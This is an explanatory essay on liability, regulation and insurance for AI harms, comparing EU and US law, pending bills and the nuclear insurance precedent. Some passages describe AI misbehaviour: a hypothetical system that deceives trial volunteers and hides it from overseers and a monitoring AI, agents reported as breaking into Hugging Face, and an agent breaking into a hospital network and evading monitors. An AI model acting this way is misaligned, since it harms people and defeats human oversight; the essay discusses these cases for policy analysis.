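Developers choose how to train and test a model, and usually have the most money, but they cannot control everything others do with their work. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis as a result. He would hold the university responsible unless the developer had reason to distrust it. If the developer had to pay anyway, it might stop sharing its models with universities.

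Buterin's most unusual suggestion is to make owners or operators pay when an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. Companies and laboratories would then have a reason to secure their systems. But this rule would also mean suing the victims of a break-in. A small hospital with old computers might face a claim it could not pay, while the company whose model broke in paid nothing.

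The law can encourage both sides to take care. Shavell analyses accidents that both the injurer and the victim could have helped to prevent, and finds that both will take proper care if the injurer is strictly liable unless the victim was careless. A similar rule could work for AI. A developer would pay for damage to a hospital with reasonable security, but not to one that had left a known flaw open for a year.

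### Liability compared with regulation

A government can also regulate developers by telling them in advance what precautions to take. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer is likely to be sued, and how much each system costs to run.

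Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies understand their activities better than officials do. Frontier AI developers usually do, since they hold much of the expertise and most of the test results. Courts can also examine a failure that has already happened, while regulators must act beforehand. Weil adds, in a 2025 essay published by the research institute LawAI, that legislators can adopt liability without first agreeing on how large the risk is, because the payments will depend on the harm that occurs. But companies know more than officials only if they look for risks, and even they understand the worst risks poorly.

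Judged by ability to pay alone, liability suits only harms that a developer could afford to pay for. A large company could compensate the victims of a serious cyberattack, but not those of a pandemic.

A developer's chance of being sued depends on the kind of harm. Investigators may be able to trace a system that escapes from a developer's own computers, as happened with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Misuse of a downloaded model is much harder to trace, and when harm is spread over millions of people, each may lose too little to justify suing.

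Liability is slightly cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors must be paid every year. But there are so few companies at the frontier that a regulator could be small, and its budget would be tiny compared with the potential damage.

Liability meets Shavell's conditions fairly well for ordinary accidents but badly for catastrophes, mainly because no developer could pay the damages. In the 1983 working-paper version of the article, Shavell wrote that governments should directly control activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, another Shavell paper from that year, shows that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk enough alone, because regulators know too little and some injurers escape lawsuits or cannot pay.

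### Damages for near misses

The threat of a lawsuit cannot deter anyone from causing a disaster that would leave nobody to sue or no working courts, such as human extinction. Even a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company responsible, so, as Weil points out in the magazine Noema, the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm is larger.

Weil proposes charging developers for these risks earlier, in smaller cases. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe.

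In his example, a company asks an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. It hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system meant to monitor it. The drug makes the participants very ill. A hundred of them sue for $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each plaintiff would receive another $20 million.

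US courts would not award such punitive damages today. They usually require malice or recklessness, which few plaintiffs could prove, and they dislike awards many times the actual loss. Here the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil says that state courts or legislatures could change these rules. He admits that the 0.2% would be very hard to estimate, but argues that every policy on AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed.

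Another weakness is that a $2 billion award makes the developer bear the full risk only if the deployment was certain to lead to such a lawsuit. If only one deployment in ten would lead to one, the developer expects to pay $200 million for imposing a $2 billion risk. Shavell's rule would then raise the award tenfold, to $20 billion, and the company might be unable to pay that either. Weil accepts that his proposal works poorly if warning shots are unlikely.

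Developers might also learn to prevent warning shots without reducing the risk of catastrophe. For example, they could train a system not to deceive trial volunteers without changing whatever made it willing to deceive. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this was a danger. He would make punitive damages depend on how closely the smaller harm is linked to the catastrophe, so that a developer pays them only where the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of the catastrophe. Courts would need to understand AI systems quite well to judge this.

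### Reasons not to look

Ramakrishnan's most serious criticism applies to every form of liability. A developer that investigates its model's dangers creates evidence that plaintiffs can use. The test results may help to show that the model caused an injury and that the company knew about the danger, and this knowledge exposes it to punitive damages. Liability therefore tempts developers to investigate less so that they have less evidence to hand over. Ramakrishnan says that makers of toxic substances have faced the same temptation. He thinks the problem is worse with AI because governments and the public rely so heavily on a few developers to find out what the risks are.

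One possible reply is strict liability, under which a developer gains no defence by staying ignorant. Ramakrishnan calls this a partial cure at most. Juries would still award more against a company that knew of the danger, and a strictly liable company would have even more to lose from evidence that its model can cause harm. Weil's punitive damages could add to the problem, because a court would base its estimate of the catastrophic risk largely on the developer's own tests, and an alarming result could cost the company billions of dollars.

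But lawsuits also bring out information. Plaintiffs who have to prove negligence investigate what a company did, and one complaint over a teenager's suicide alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. Developers have also continued to publish bad news. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The effect he describes is hard to measure because outsiders don't know which tests a company decided not to run.

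Legislators could reduce the temptation. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that harm someone after failing to investigate and disclose such incidents, or after failing to hire independent evaluators. He thinks even these changes would probably not be enough, and that the law must also require developers to investigate their risks, with independent parties checking that they do. He was more optimistic in 2024, when he recommended building on tort law because regulation might be premature. He changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

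Weil still wants liability to be the main policy, with others filling the gaps, but he acknowledges that it cannot cover some harms. Suppose Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese companies learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts people. No court would hold Meta responsible, although its decision contributed to the harm. Weil therefore accepts that governments may need to regulate open-weight releases directly.

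### Slow courts

A tort case can take years, sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment. By then, anyone may be able to download a better model than the one in dispute. Because most claims settle, judges also get few chances to say what the law requires of AI developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues see one advantage in the delay, since companies dread long lawsuits and may take more care to avoid them.

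For liability to help within Buterin's five years, developers have to change their behaviour before courts have decided many cases. That is difficult when they don't know what the rules will be. Courts haven't settled when a developer must pay for what its users do, or whether a model is a product, in which case stricter rules might apply. Weil therefore wants legislatures to write the rules in advance.

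## Who pays under present law and pending bills

Legislatures have written few liability rules for AI. In December 2026, most US victims of AI harm would have to rely on ordinary tort law. The European Union is about to hold software makers liable for defective products, but it did not design the new rules for catastrophes.

### The European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers software, whether customers install it or use it online, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt only if the developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, so some companies that release open-weight models can still be liable.

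The victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning after release.

The directive also makes a defect and its link to the harm easier to prove. Once a victim has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court will presume a defect if the company refuses, if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that the defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

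These rules help when an injury is hard to trace through the inner workings of a model. But only individuals can claim, so a hospital cannot use the directive to recover the cost of its wrecked equipment. Individuals can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. A developer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. The defence could matter a great deal if an AI system behaves in a way nobody predicted.

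In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for victims who sue over carelessness. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume that a company's fault caused what its AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it foresaw no agreement. Each of the 27 member states therefore still applies its own law to claims based on carelessness, including claims by businesses.

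### The United States

In the US, a victim can sue for negligence or under a state's product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. To show that a design is defective, the victim often has to identify a safer design the company could have used.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it, so the law does not create strict liability.

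California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). California's law is already in force, and the other two take effect in January 2027.

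None of the three gives victims a right to sue over a violation, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. State officials enforce them, and IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* puts the maximum penalties at $1 million to $3 million. Those penalties are very small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training one model, and none of the money goes to the people harmed.

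The laws may still help victims indirectly. If a company promised in its published framework to test for a danger and didn't, a jury could treat the broken promise as evidence of negligence. A company that kept its promises could use the framework to show that it took care.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Whether product liability law covers AI is still disputed. US courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product. But in May 2025, a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot app as one, in a suit against its maker, Character.AI, by a mother whose teenage son had killed himself. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes the ruling as a sign that courts are becoming more willing to treat software as a product. The judge applied product liability only to flaws in the app's design, not to the ideas its chatbots expressed.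 The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

California courts disagree with one another. In a social media case brought by a plaintiff known as K.G.M., the judge decided that the platforms were not products, so the jury never considered the product liability claims. K.G.M. still won on negligence, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains.

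The largest group of chatbot cases is in San Francisco, where a state court began coordinating twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Some plaintiffs argue that it was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. In early December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reported that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

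In April 2026, a federal judge refused on procedural grounds to dismiss or pause another suit, over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The judge found that the cases in state court would not resolve every claim, and did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Many of their claims resemble ones that Meta settled in August.

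Most of these cases are only loosely relevant to catastrophic harm, because they concern a chatbot's effect on its user. The suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University are more relevant, since they involve someone using AI to hurt other people. In October, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of them. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If courts accept the second argument, developers could use it again after a chatbot helps a terrorist make a biological weapon.

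OpenAI has also invoked the constitutional protection of free speech. A widow whose husband died in the shooting replied that this cannot shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The defence would be weaker for an AI agent that breaks into a computer network, because a break-in is an act and no human reader decides what to do with the output. The K.G.M. verdict also suggests that victims of such an attack might win by proving negligence, without showing that the agent is a product.

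### Three approaches in proposed legislation

Supporters of new liability laws want very different things. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, while its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would apply ordinary product liability law to frontier models. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create federal product liability for AI of every kind. An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would do almost the opposite of the ARCH Act by protecting frontier developers from liability for catastrophes if they meet certain conditions.

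| | ARCH Act | AI LEAD Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or over $1 billion in property damage | Physical, property, financial and reputational harm, and serious distress | Whatever state product liability law covers | Death or serious injury of 100 people, or $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or an AI system's own criminal conduct |
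| Developers | Those that have used over 10^26 operations in a training run and also control a frontier model | All | Those that meet either of the ARCH Act's two conditions | Those that have trained a model with over 10^26 operations or $100 million of compute |
| What victims must prove | That the model caused the harm | A defect, carelessness or a broken warranty, and that it caused the harm | A defect, and that it caused the harm | That the shield does not apply, and then their case under ordinary law |
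| Main defences | The model did not cause the harm; for published weights, the harm was unforeseeable | No reasonable safer design existed; somebody else's substantial modification was the sole cause | Somebody else altered the model in an unforeseeable way | The developer was not reckless, and published and followed a safety protocol |
| Who else may pay | Other frontier developers that contributed to the model | Deployers that modify or misuse the system, or whose developer cannot pay | Distributors and deployers | Deployers and users, under ordinary law |
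| Status | Model bill | Introduced in September 2025; not passed | Model bill | Back in the Senate's Assignments committee since May 2026 |

The case for the ARCH Act is that a victim cannot prove carelessness when only the AI lab has access to the evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) also argues that frontier AI, like blasting or storing explosives, remains very risky even with safeguards. It objects that developers use contracts to pass liability on to smaller businesses that can do little to test or fix a model. Both of the institute's bills would make such contracts unenforceable.

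The institute's ARCH Act covers a company that has both carried out a training run of over 10^26 operations and controls a frontier model, while its product liability bill covers a company that meets either condition. Epoch AI estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 6% of that compute to train. If Moonshot had never trained anything larger, the ARCH Act would not apply to it however much damage its model did, but the product liability bill could. The threshold applies to a company's largest training run, so a company that has crossed it once would also be liable for its smaller frontier models.

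The ARCH Act also makes developers of open-weight models strictly liable, for five years, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of those models or of models derived from them. This would remove much of the advantage a developer gets from having no record of what its users do. Five years should cover the most dangerous period for most models, since better ones usually replace them much sooner.

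Supporters of the AI LEAD Act emphasise everyday harms. According to the bill's findings, teenagers have died after chatbots exploited them, and clear rules would help developers as well as victims. One group quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* points out that product liability already covers products from car brakes to aspirin.

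The AI LEAD Act fits catastrophic risk less well. A claimant who blames a model's design must normally show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. If a highly capable system escapes control and nobody knows how to build a safe one, there may be no such alternative. The bill makes an exception for a "manifestly unreasonable" design, and a victim could argue that releasing an uncontrollable system meets that description. It is also unclear whether the alternative-design test applies to the bill's separate strict liability claim for products that are defective and unreasonably dangerous, because the test refers to claims based on carelessness.

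The Frontier AI Product Liability Act gives courts more guidance on what makes a model defective. They would consider whether a person could realistically have understood and stopped what the model was doing, and an off switch that is impractical to use would not be enough. Poor testing would count against the developer, as would failing to keep records for the required six years. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from investigating their models, because a company that doesn't look for dangers would weaken its defence.

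OpenAI supported SB 3444. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) called this a marked shift from mainly opposing restrictive bills. The company has long argued for consistent national rules over a patchwork of state laws. A developer could meet the bill's conditions by committing to the EU's code of practice or by signing an agreement that gives a federal agency access to its models for testing. Supporters could cite Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument for reducing the liability of firms that meet government safety standards.

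That argument gives SB 3444 limited support, because the bill lets each developer write its own standard. The safety protocol must summarise how the developer tests for dangers and reduces them, but the bill doesn't require the tests to be good. The developer has to follow the protocol only until it releases the model, so it could neglect monitoring afterwards without losing the shield. It could also skip the publishing requirements for a new model if it reasonably foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated.

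The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) missed its committee deadline on May 22, 2026, and will lapse when the current legislature ends in January unless lawmakers revive it. The safety law Illinois adopted, SB 315, began as a separate bill.

### One accident under each rule

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, publishes and follows a safety protocol, and takes reasonable care. A software company uses the model, as the developer intended, to run an agent that maintains billing systems. While unsupervised, the agent breaks into a hospital group's network to find missing records and disables medical equipment. This kills 120 patients and seriously injures 150 others. Courts value the losses of the patients and their families at $900 million, and the ruined equipment at $200 million. The developer can afford to pay all of it.

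| Rule | Patients and families ($900 million) | Hospital group ($200 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US law | Nothing for negligence; full recovery possible if the court treats the model as a product and finds a defect | Same |
| EU directive | Full recovery if they prove a defect or the court presumes one | Nothing under the directive |
| ARCH Act | Full recovery from the developer | Full recovery from the developer |
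| AI LEAD Act | Full recovery if they prove a defect | Uncertain |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Full recovery if they prove a defect, possibly shared with the software company | Same |
| SB 3444 | Nothing from the developer | Nothing from the developer |

Only the ARCH Act requires the developer to pay without any argument about the model's design. Under the product liability rules, the patients might point to a monitor that would have stopped the agent when it entered an unfamiliar network. They would have a strong case if such a monitor existed at a reasonable cost, but a much harder one if the agent could have evaded every monitor then available.

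It is unclear whether the hospital group could sue under the AI LEAD Act. The bill's definition of a claimant includes corporations, but the clause that creates the right to sue lists only government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals.

SB 3444 protects the developer because more than 100 people died or suffered serious injury, and the agent, acting without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a human did it. The victims could still sue the software company, which the bill doesn't protect. They would have to show that the company was careless to leave the agent unsupervised, and even then a small firm could pay only a fraction of $1.1 billion.

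The thresholds produce some odd results. If the agent had killed 60 patients and seriously injured 30, SB 3444 would no longer protect the developer, because there would be fewer than 100 deaths and serious injuries and less than $1 billion in property damage. The ARCH Act could still apply, since hospitals are critical infrastructure. But if an AI system killed 99 people through bad medical advice and did no other harm, the ARCH Act would not apply. One more death would make the developer strictly liable. Under SB 3444, passing the same threshold could instead free a developer from liability, provided the deaths resulted from a weapon or from an AI system's own criminal conduct.

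Liability also depends on who directs the attack. If human hackers had used the model to break into the hospitals, SB 3444 would not protect the developer, because people would have been in control and no weapon of mass destruction would be involved. Under the ARCH Act, the developer would probably argue that the hackers, not its model, caused the harm. A bill from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy deals more directly with hacking by AI agents and would make both operators and developers liable under civil and criminal law, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

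### How federal law could change the result

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can also pre-empt state law by barring states from regulating a subject, even where their rules would be compatible with federal ones. Since most of the liability rules above are state law, a single federal act could remove, preserve or replace them.

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in the House. It would block state rules on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But The Hill's *House lawmakers introduce draft for national AI framework* (2026) reported that the draft expressly spares common law and laws of general applicability. So a victim could still sue a developer for negligence.

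The ARCH Act would be more vulnerable because it is a statute aimed specifically at companies that develop frontier models. A developer could argue that it regulates development and that the federal law blocks it. If a state's highest court instead decided on its own that developing frontier AI is abnormally dangerous, the resulting strict liability would be common law and more likely to survive. The wording of such an exception could decide whether the victims in the example receive $1.1 billion or have to prove a defect.

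Some draft bills would replace state rules with federal ones. Senator Marsha Blackburn's would pre-empt state AI frameworks but create new federal claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care directly benefits victims only if they can sue when a company breaches it. If only the government could enforce the duty and the law also blocked state negligence claims, victims would be worse off than they are now.

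The AI LEAD Act would mostly add to state law. It would override only state rules that conflict with it and would let states set stronger protections, so it could coexist with the ARCH Act. But SB 3444's shield would conflict with the federal right to sue, so the patients in the example could still claim their $900 million in federal court. They could do so even if the accident happened before the AI LEAD Act passed, because the act would cover any suit filed after enactment.

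SB 3444 would also stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. A federal law that required safety reports but had no liability provisions might therefore expose developers in Illinois to ordinary lawsuits again. The bill does not specify whether the shield would still cover accidents that happened before then.

Congress is unlikely to settle these questions before the new year. Pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and Durbin is retiring from the Senate. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and they plan legislation on AI testing and consumer protection that may also clarify when companies are liable, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). One candidate is Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to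 sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). President Trump could veto any bill they pass.

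## When the damage exceeds what a company can pay

Victims can collect only what the developer has, whatever liability rule a legislature chooses. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Its victims receive too little, and the company has too little reason to be careful because it does not pay for harm beyond its assets.

In the earlier example, the Hand formula required $300 million of safeguards because halving a 1% risk of a $100 billion disaster was worth $500 million. Now suppose the developer has only $20 billion to lose. Under strict liability, the safeguards reduce its expected loss from $200 million to $100 million. It would be spending $300 million to save $100 million, so it doesn't adopt them.

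Under a negligence rule, taking due care removes the developer's liability, so the safeguards would save it the whole $200 million, which is still less than they cost. The table shows how the decision changes as the developer has more to lose.

| Amount at stake | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does the developer pay $300 million for safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 million | $200 million | No |
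| $40 billion | $200 million | $400 million | Only under negligence |
| $60 billion | $300 million | $600 million | Yes under negligence; breaks even under strict liability |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $1 billion | Yes |

Ramakrishnan counts this difference in favour of negligence. He imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but a disaster would cause $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Under strict liability, a disaster bankrupts the developer either way, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer one might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care. This argument depends on juries staying open to that defence after a trillion-dollar disaster, which is doubtful.

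Some developers could pay much larger claims than others. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay a $20 billion claim, but it could plausibly bankrupt many of the start-ups, according to Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). His figures have dated quickly. He valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, but in May 2026 the company raised $65 billion in a single funding round that valued it at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Victims still can't count on a company's market value to cover their claims, because investors would probably mark it down sharply after a disaster.

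### Compulsory insurance

A company gains little by insuring against losses it would never have to pay, so a law has to require the insurance. The insurer sets a premium based on its estimate of the risk, and the company pays it whether or not anything goes wrong. The risk of a remote disaster then becomes a regular expense that the company can reduce by being careful.

Suppose the developer must buy $20 billion of cover in addition to the $20 billion it already has at stake, and the premium equals the insurer's expected loss. Under strict liability, the safeguards reduce the premium from $200 million to $100 million. The developer also saves $100 million on its own assets, but the total saving of $200 million is still less than the safeguards cost. Under negligence, the developer saves $400 million by installing the safeguards, so it installs them.

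Strict liability would change the decision only if the company had more than $40 billion of insurance. Trout estimates that private insurers will cover a single company for at most $20 billion, based on the most they provide to businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators.

Insurers can also inspect a company, insist on safety standards before selling it a policy, and refuse claims if it breaks the terms. They sometimes pay for research, as US car insurers do through an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. There is some evidence that compulsory cover works. Trout cites research by the economist Judson Boomhower, which found that an insurance requirement improved outcomes in oil and gas drilling.

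Insurance can fail through moral hazard, the temptation to take less care when somebody else will pay. Weil would limit this by having the insurer pay only after the developer has lost all its own assets. The insurer can also charge careful companies less, but only if it can tell which ones are careful.

Insurers would also struggle to set the price, because they have no records of AI catastrophes to compare with their records of millions of car accidents. If the insurer in the example thought the risk was 0.1% and that safeguards would halve it, its discount for installing them would be $10 million instead of $100 million. Competition can make such mistakes more likely, since the insurer that most underestimates the risk can offer the lowest price.

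Insurers could also face many claims at once. They can usually rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year, but one flaw in a widely used model could injure people wherever it is used. US property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so a single $1 trillion disaster could use up nearly all of it.

Sceptics such as the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz point out that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or helped clients avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, accepts that insurance can make safety worse. He thinks it is most likely to help with rare catastrophes that injure outsiders, because developers already lose business if their products often harm customers.

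Trout also doubts that the money at stake is the main problem. He does not expect Sam Altman or Elon Musk to behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. In his view, the race for market share does more to discourage research on catastrophic risks. An insurer is not in that race and could hold every developer to the same minimum standard. If he is right, compulsory insurance would achieve little, even with high policy limits, unless insurers inspected developers seriously.

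### Capital, pools, bonds and the state

A regulator could instead require each developer to hold a minimum amount of capital. The company would then bear its own losses, and there would be no insurer to misjudge the risk, but nobody would inspect the company. The requirement would also be expensive. If the developer in the example had to raise its capital from $20 billion to $60 billion, tying up the extra $40 billion would cost $400 million a year even at a rate of only 1%, which is more than the safeguards themselves would cost. An insurer can cover the same losses more cheaply because it can use the same capital to back many unrelated risks. According to Trout, economic theory suggests that capital requirements are better when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and that insurance is better when it mainly controls how bad the accident will be. An AI developer influences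 both the likelihood and the severity.

In an industry pool, developers insure one another and set the premiums together. Each member has the expertise to judge the others' precautions and a reason to object to bad ones, because it would help pay for an accident. Trout wants a law that would lead a few large developers to form one specialised insurer for catastrophes, preferably a mutual, which its customers own. A single insurer would have no rival to undercut and could spread safety research among its members. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns. A pool's weakness is its small size. If its members train similar models in similar ways, one kind of failure could hit several of them. They might also agree on standards that are too lenient.

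Catastrophe bonds pay investors interest, but if a specified disaster happens, investors lose some or all of the money they put in, and it goes towards the losses. Investors set the price through the interest they demand. They can rarely supervise the company, so their main power is to refuse to buy. Many of these bonds pay out when a measurement such as wind speed or earthquake magnitude passes a set level, and AI catastrophes have no equivalent measurement. Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster could well cause technology shares to crash, so investors would want more interest.

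A government backstop pays for losses above what private insurance covers. The legislature decides what to charge, which may be nothing, and it can require more of developers than any insurer can, including a licence to operate. Trout suggests charging developers premiums for disasters that private insurers cannot cover. A premium for human extinction would in effect be a tax, since nobody would be left to claim, and it could pay for safety work. Nobody knows the right rate, which is the difficulty Weil sees in taxing AI risk. If the government charges too little, developers take risks at taxpayers' expense. The mere expectation of a government rescue can have the same effect.

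### What insurers cover in 2026

In 2025, few business insurance policies mentioned AI, which insurers call "silent AI". Brokers generally expected ordinary cover for professional mistakes, injuries, property damage and cyberattacks to pay for most of the small AI losses seen until then. Courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour. But Trout found that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and that they cap the payout on any one claim. He concluded that the economy was largely uninsured against catastrophes from advanced AI.

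Cover for smaller losses has been shrinking since then. In late 2025, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that a year later such exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most customers had not checked whether they were still covered. Many other policies still do not mention AI, which could lead to disputed claims, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*.

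Some insurers, including Trout's employer, now specialise in AI, but most companies have not bought a specialist AI policy. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to give insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, argues that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it. She also told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If that is right, insurers can't simply reuse the checklists they give customers for cyber cover.

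Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the US government to help develop an AI insurance market so that businesses adopt the technology faster, which is a different aim from preventing catastrophes. For example, an insurance policy that compensates a shop when its chatbot misquotes a price does nothing about a model that escapes from a laboratory.

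Frontier developers have limited cover too. In October 2026, Anthropic warned prospective investors that one insurer, or the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Its insurance had already not covered the full cost of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that the company has promised some other parties uncapped compensation for losses.

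### The nuclear precedent

The US faced a similar problem when it wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage investment by limiting what each company could owe after an accident, while ensuring that some money would be available for victims.

Reactor owners take on all liability to the public for nuclear damage. After a severe release of radiation, they must give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the layers of funding that pay for the damage.

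| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site | $500 million |
| Payments after the accident | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% | The same owners | About $0.8 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | Not specified |

American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurers, sells all the cover in the first layer. In 2025 it charged an average of about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Leaving aside the insurers' costs, that premium would match the expected losses if such a site had a $500 million accident about once in 450 years.

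Owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident exceeds the first. They then owe up to $158 million per reactor, but no more than $24.7 million of it each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. This protects owners from a sudden bill but could make victims wait for compensation.

No accident has cost enough to draw on the second layer. The costliest so far, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the private insurance then available. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. This supports the claim that the system can pay faster than ordinary lawsuits, though only for a fairly small accident.

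A large nuclear accident could cause more damage than the US liability cap covers. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three reactors released radiation, has passed $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar US accident would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because it spares reactor owners the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims have an assured source of money at little cost to taxpayers. Both can be right, because taxpayers pay little unless an accident exceeds the cap.

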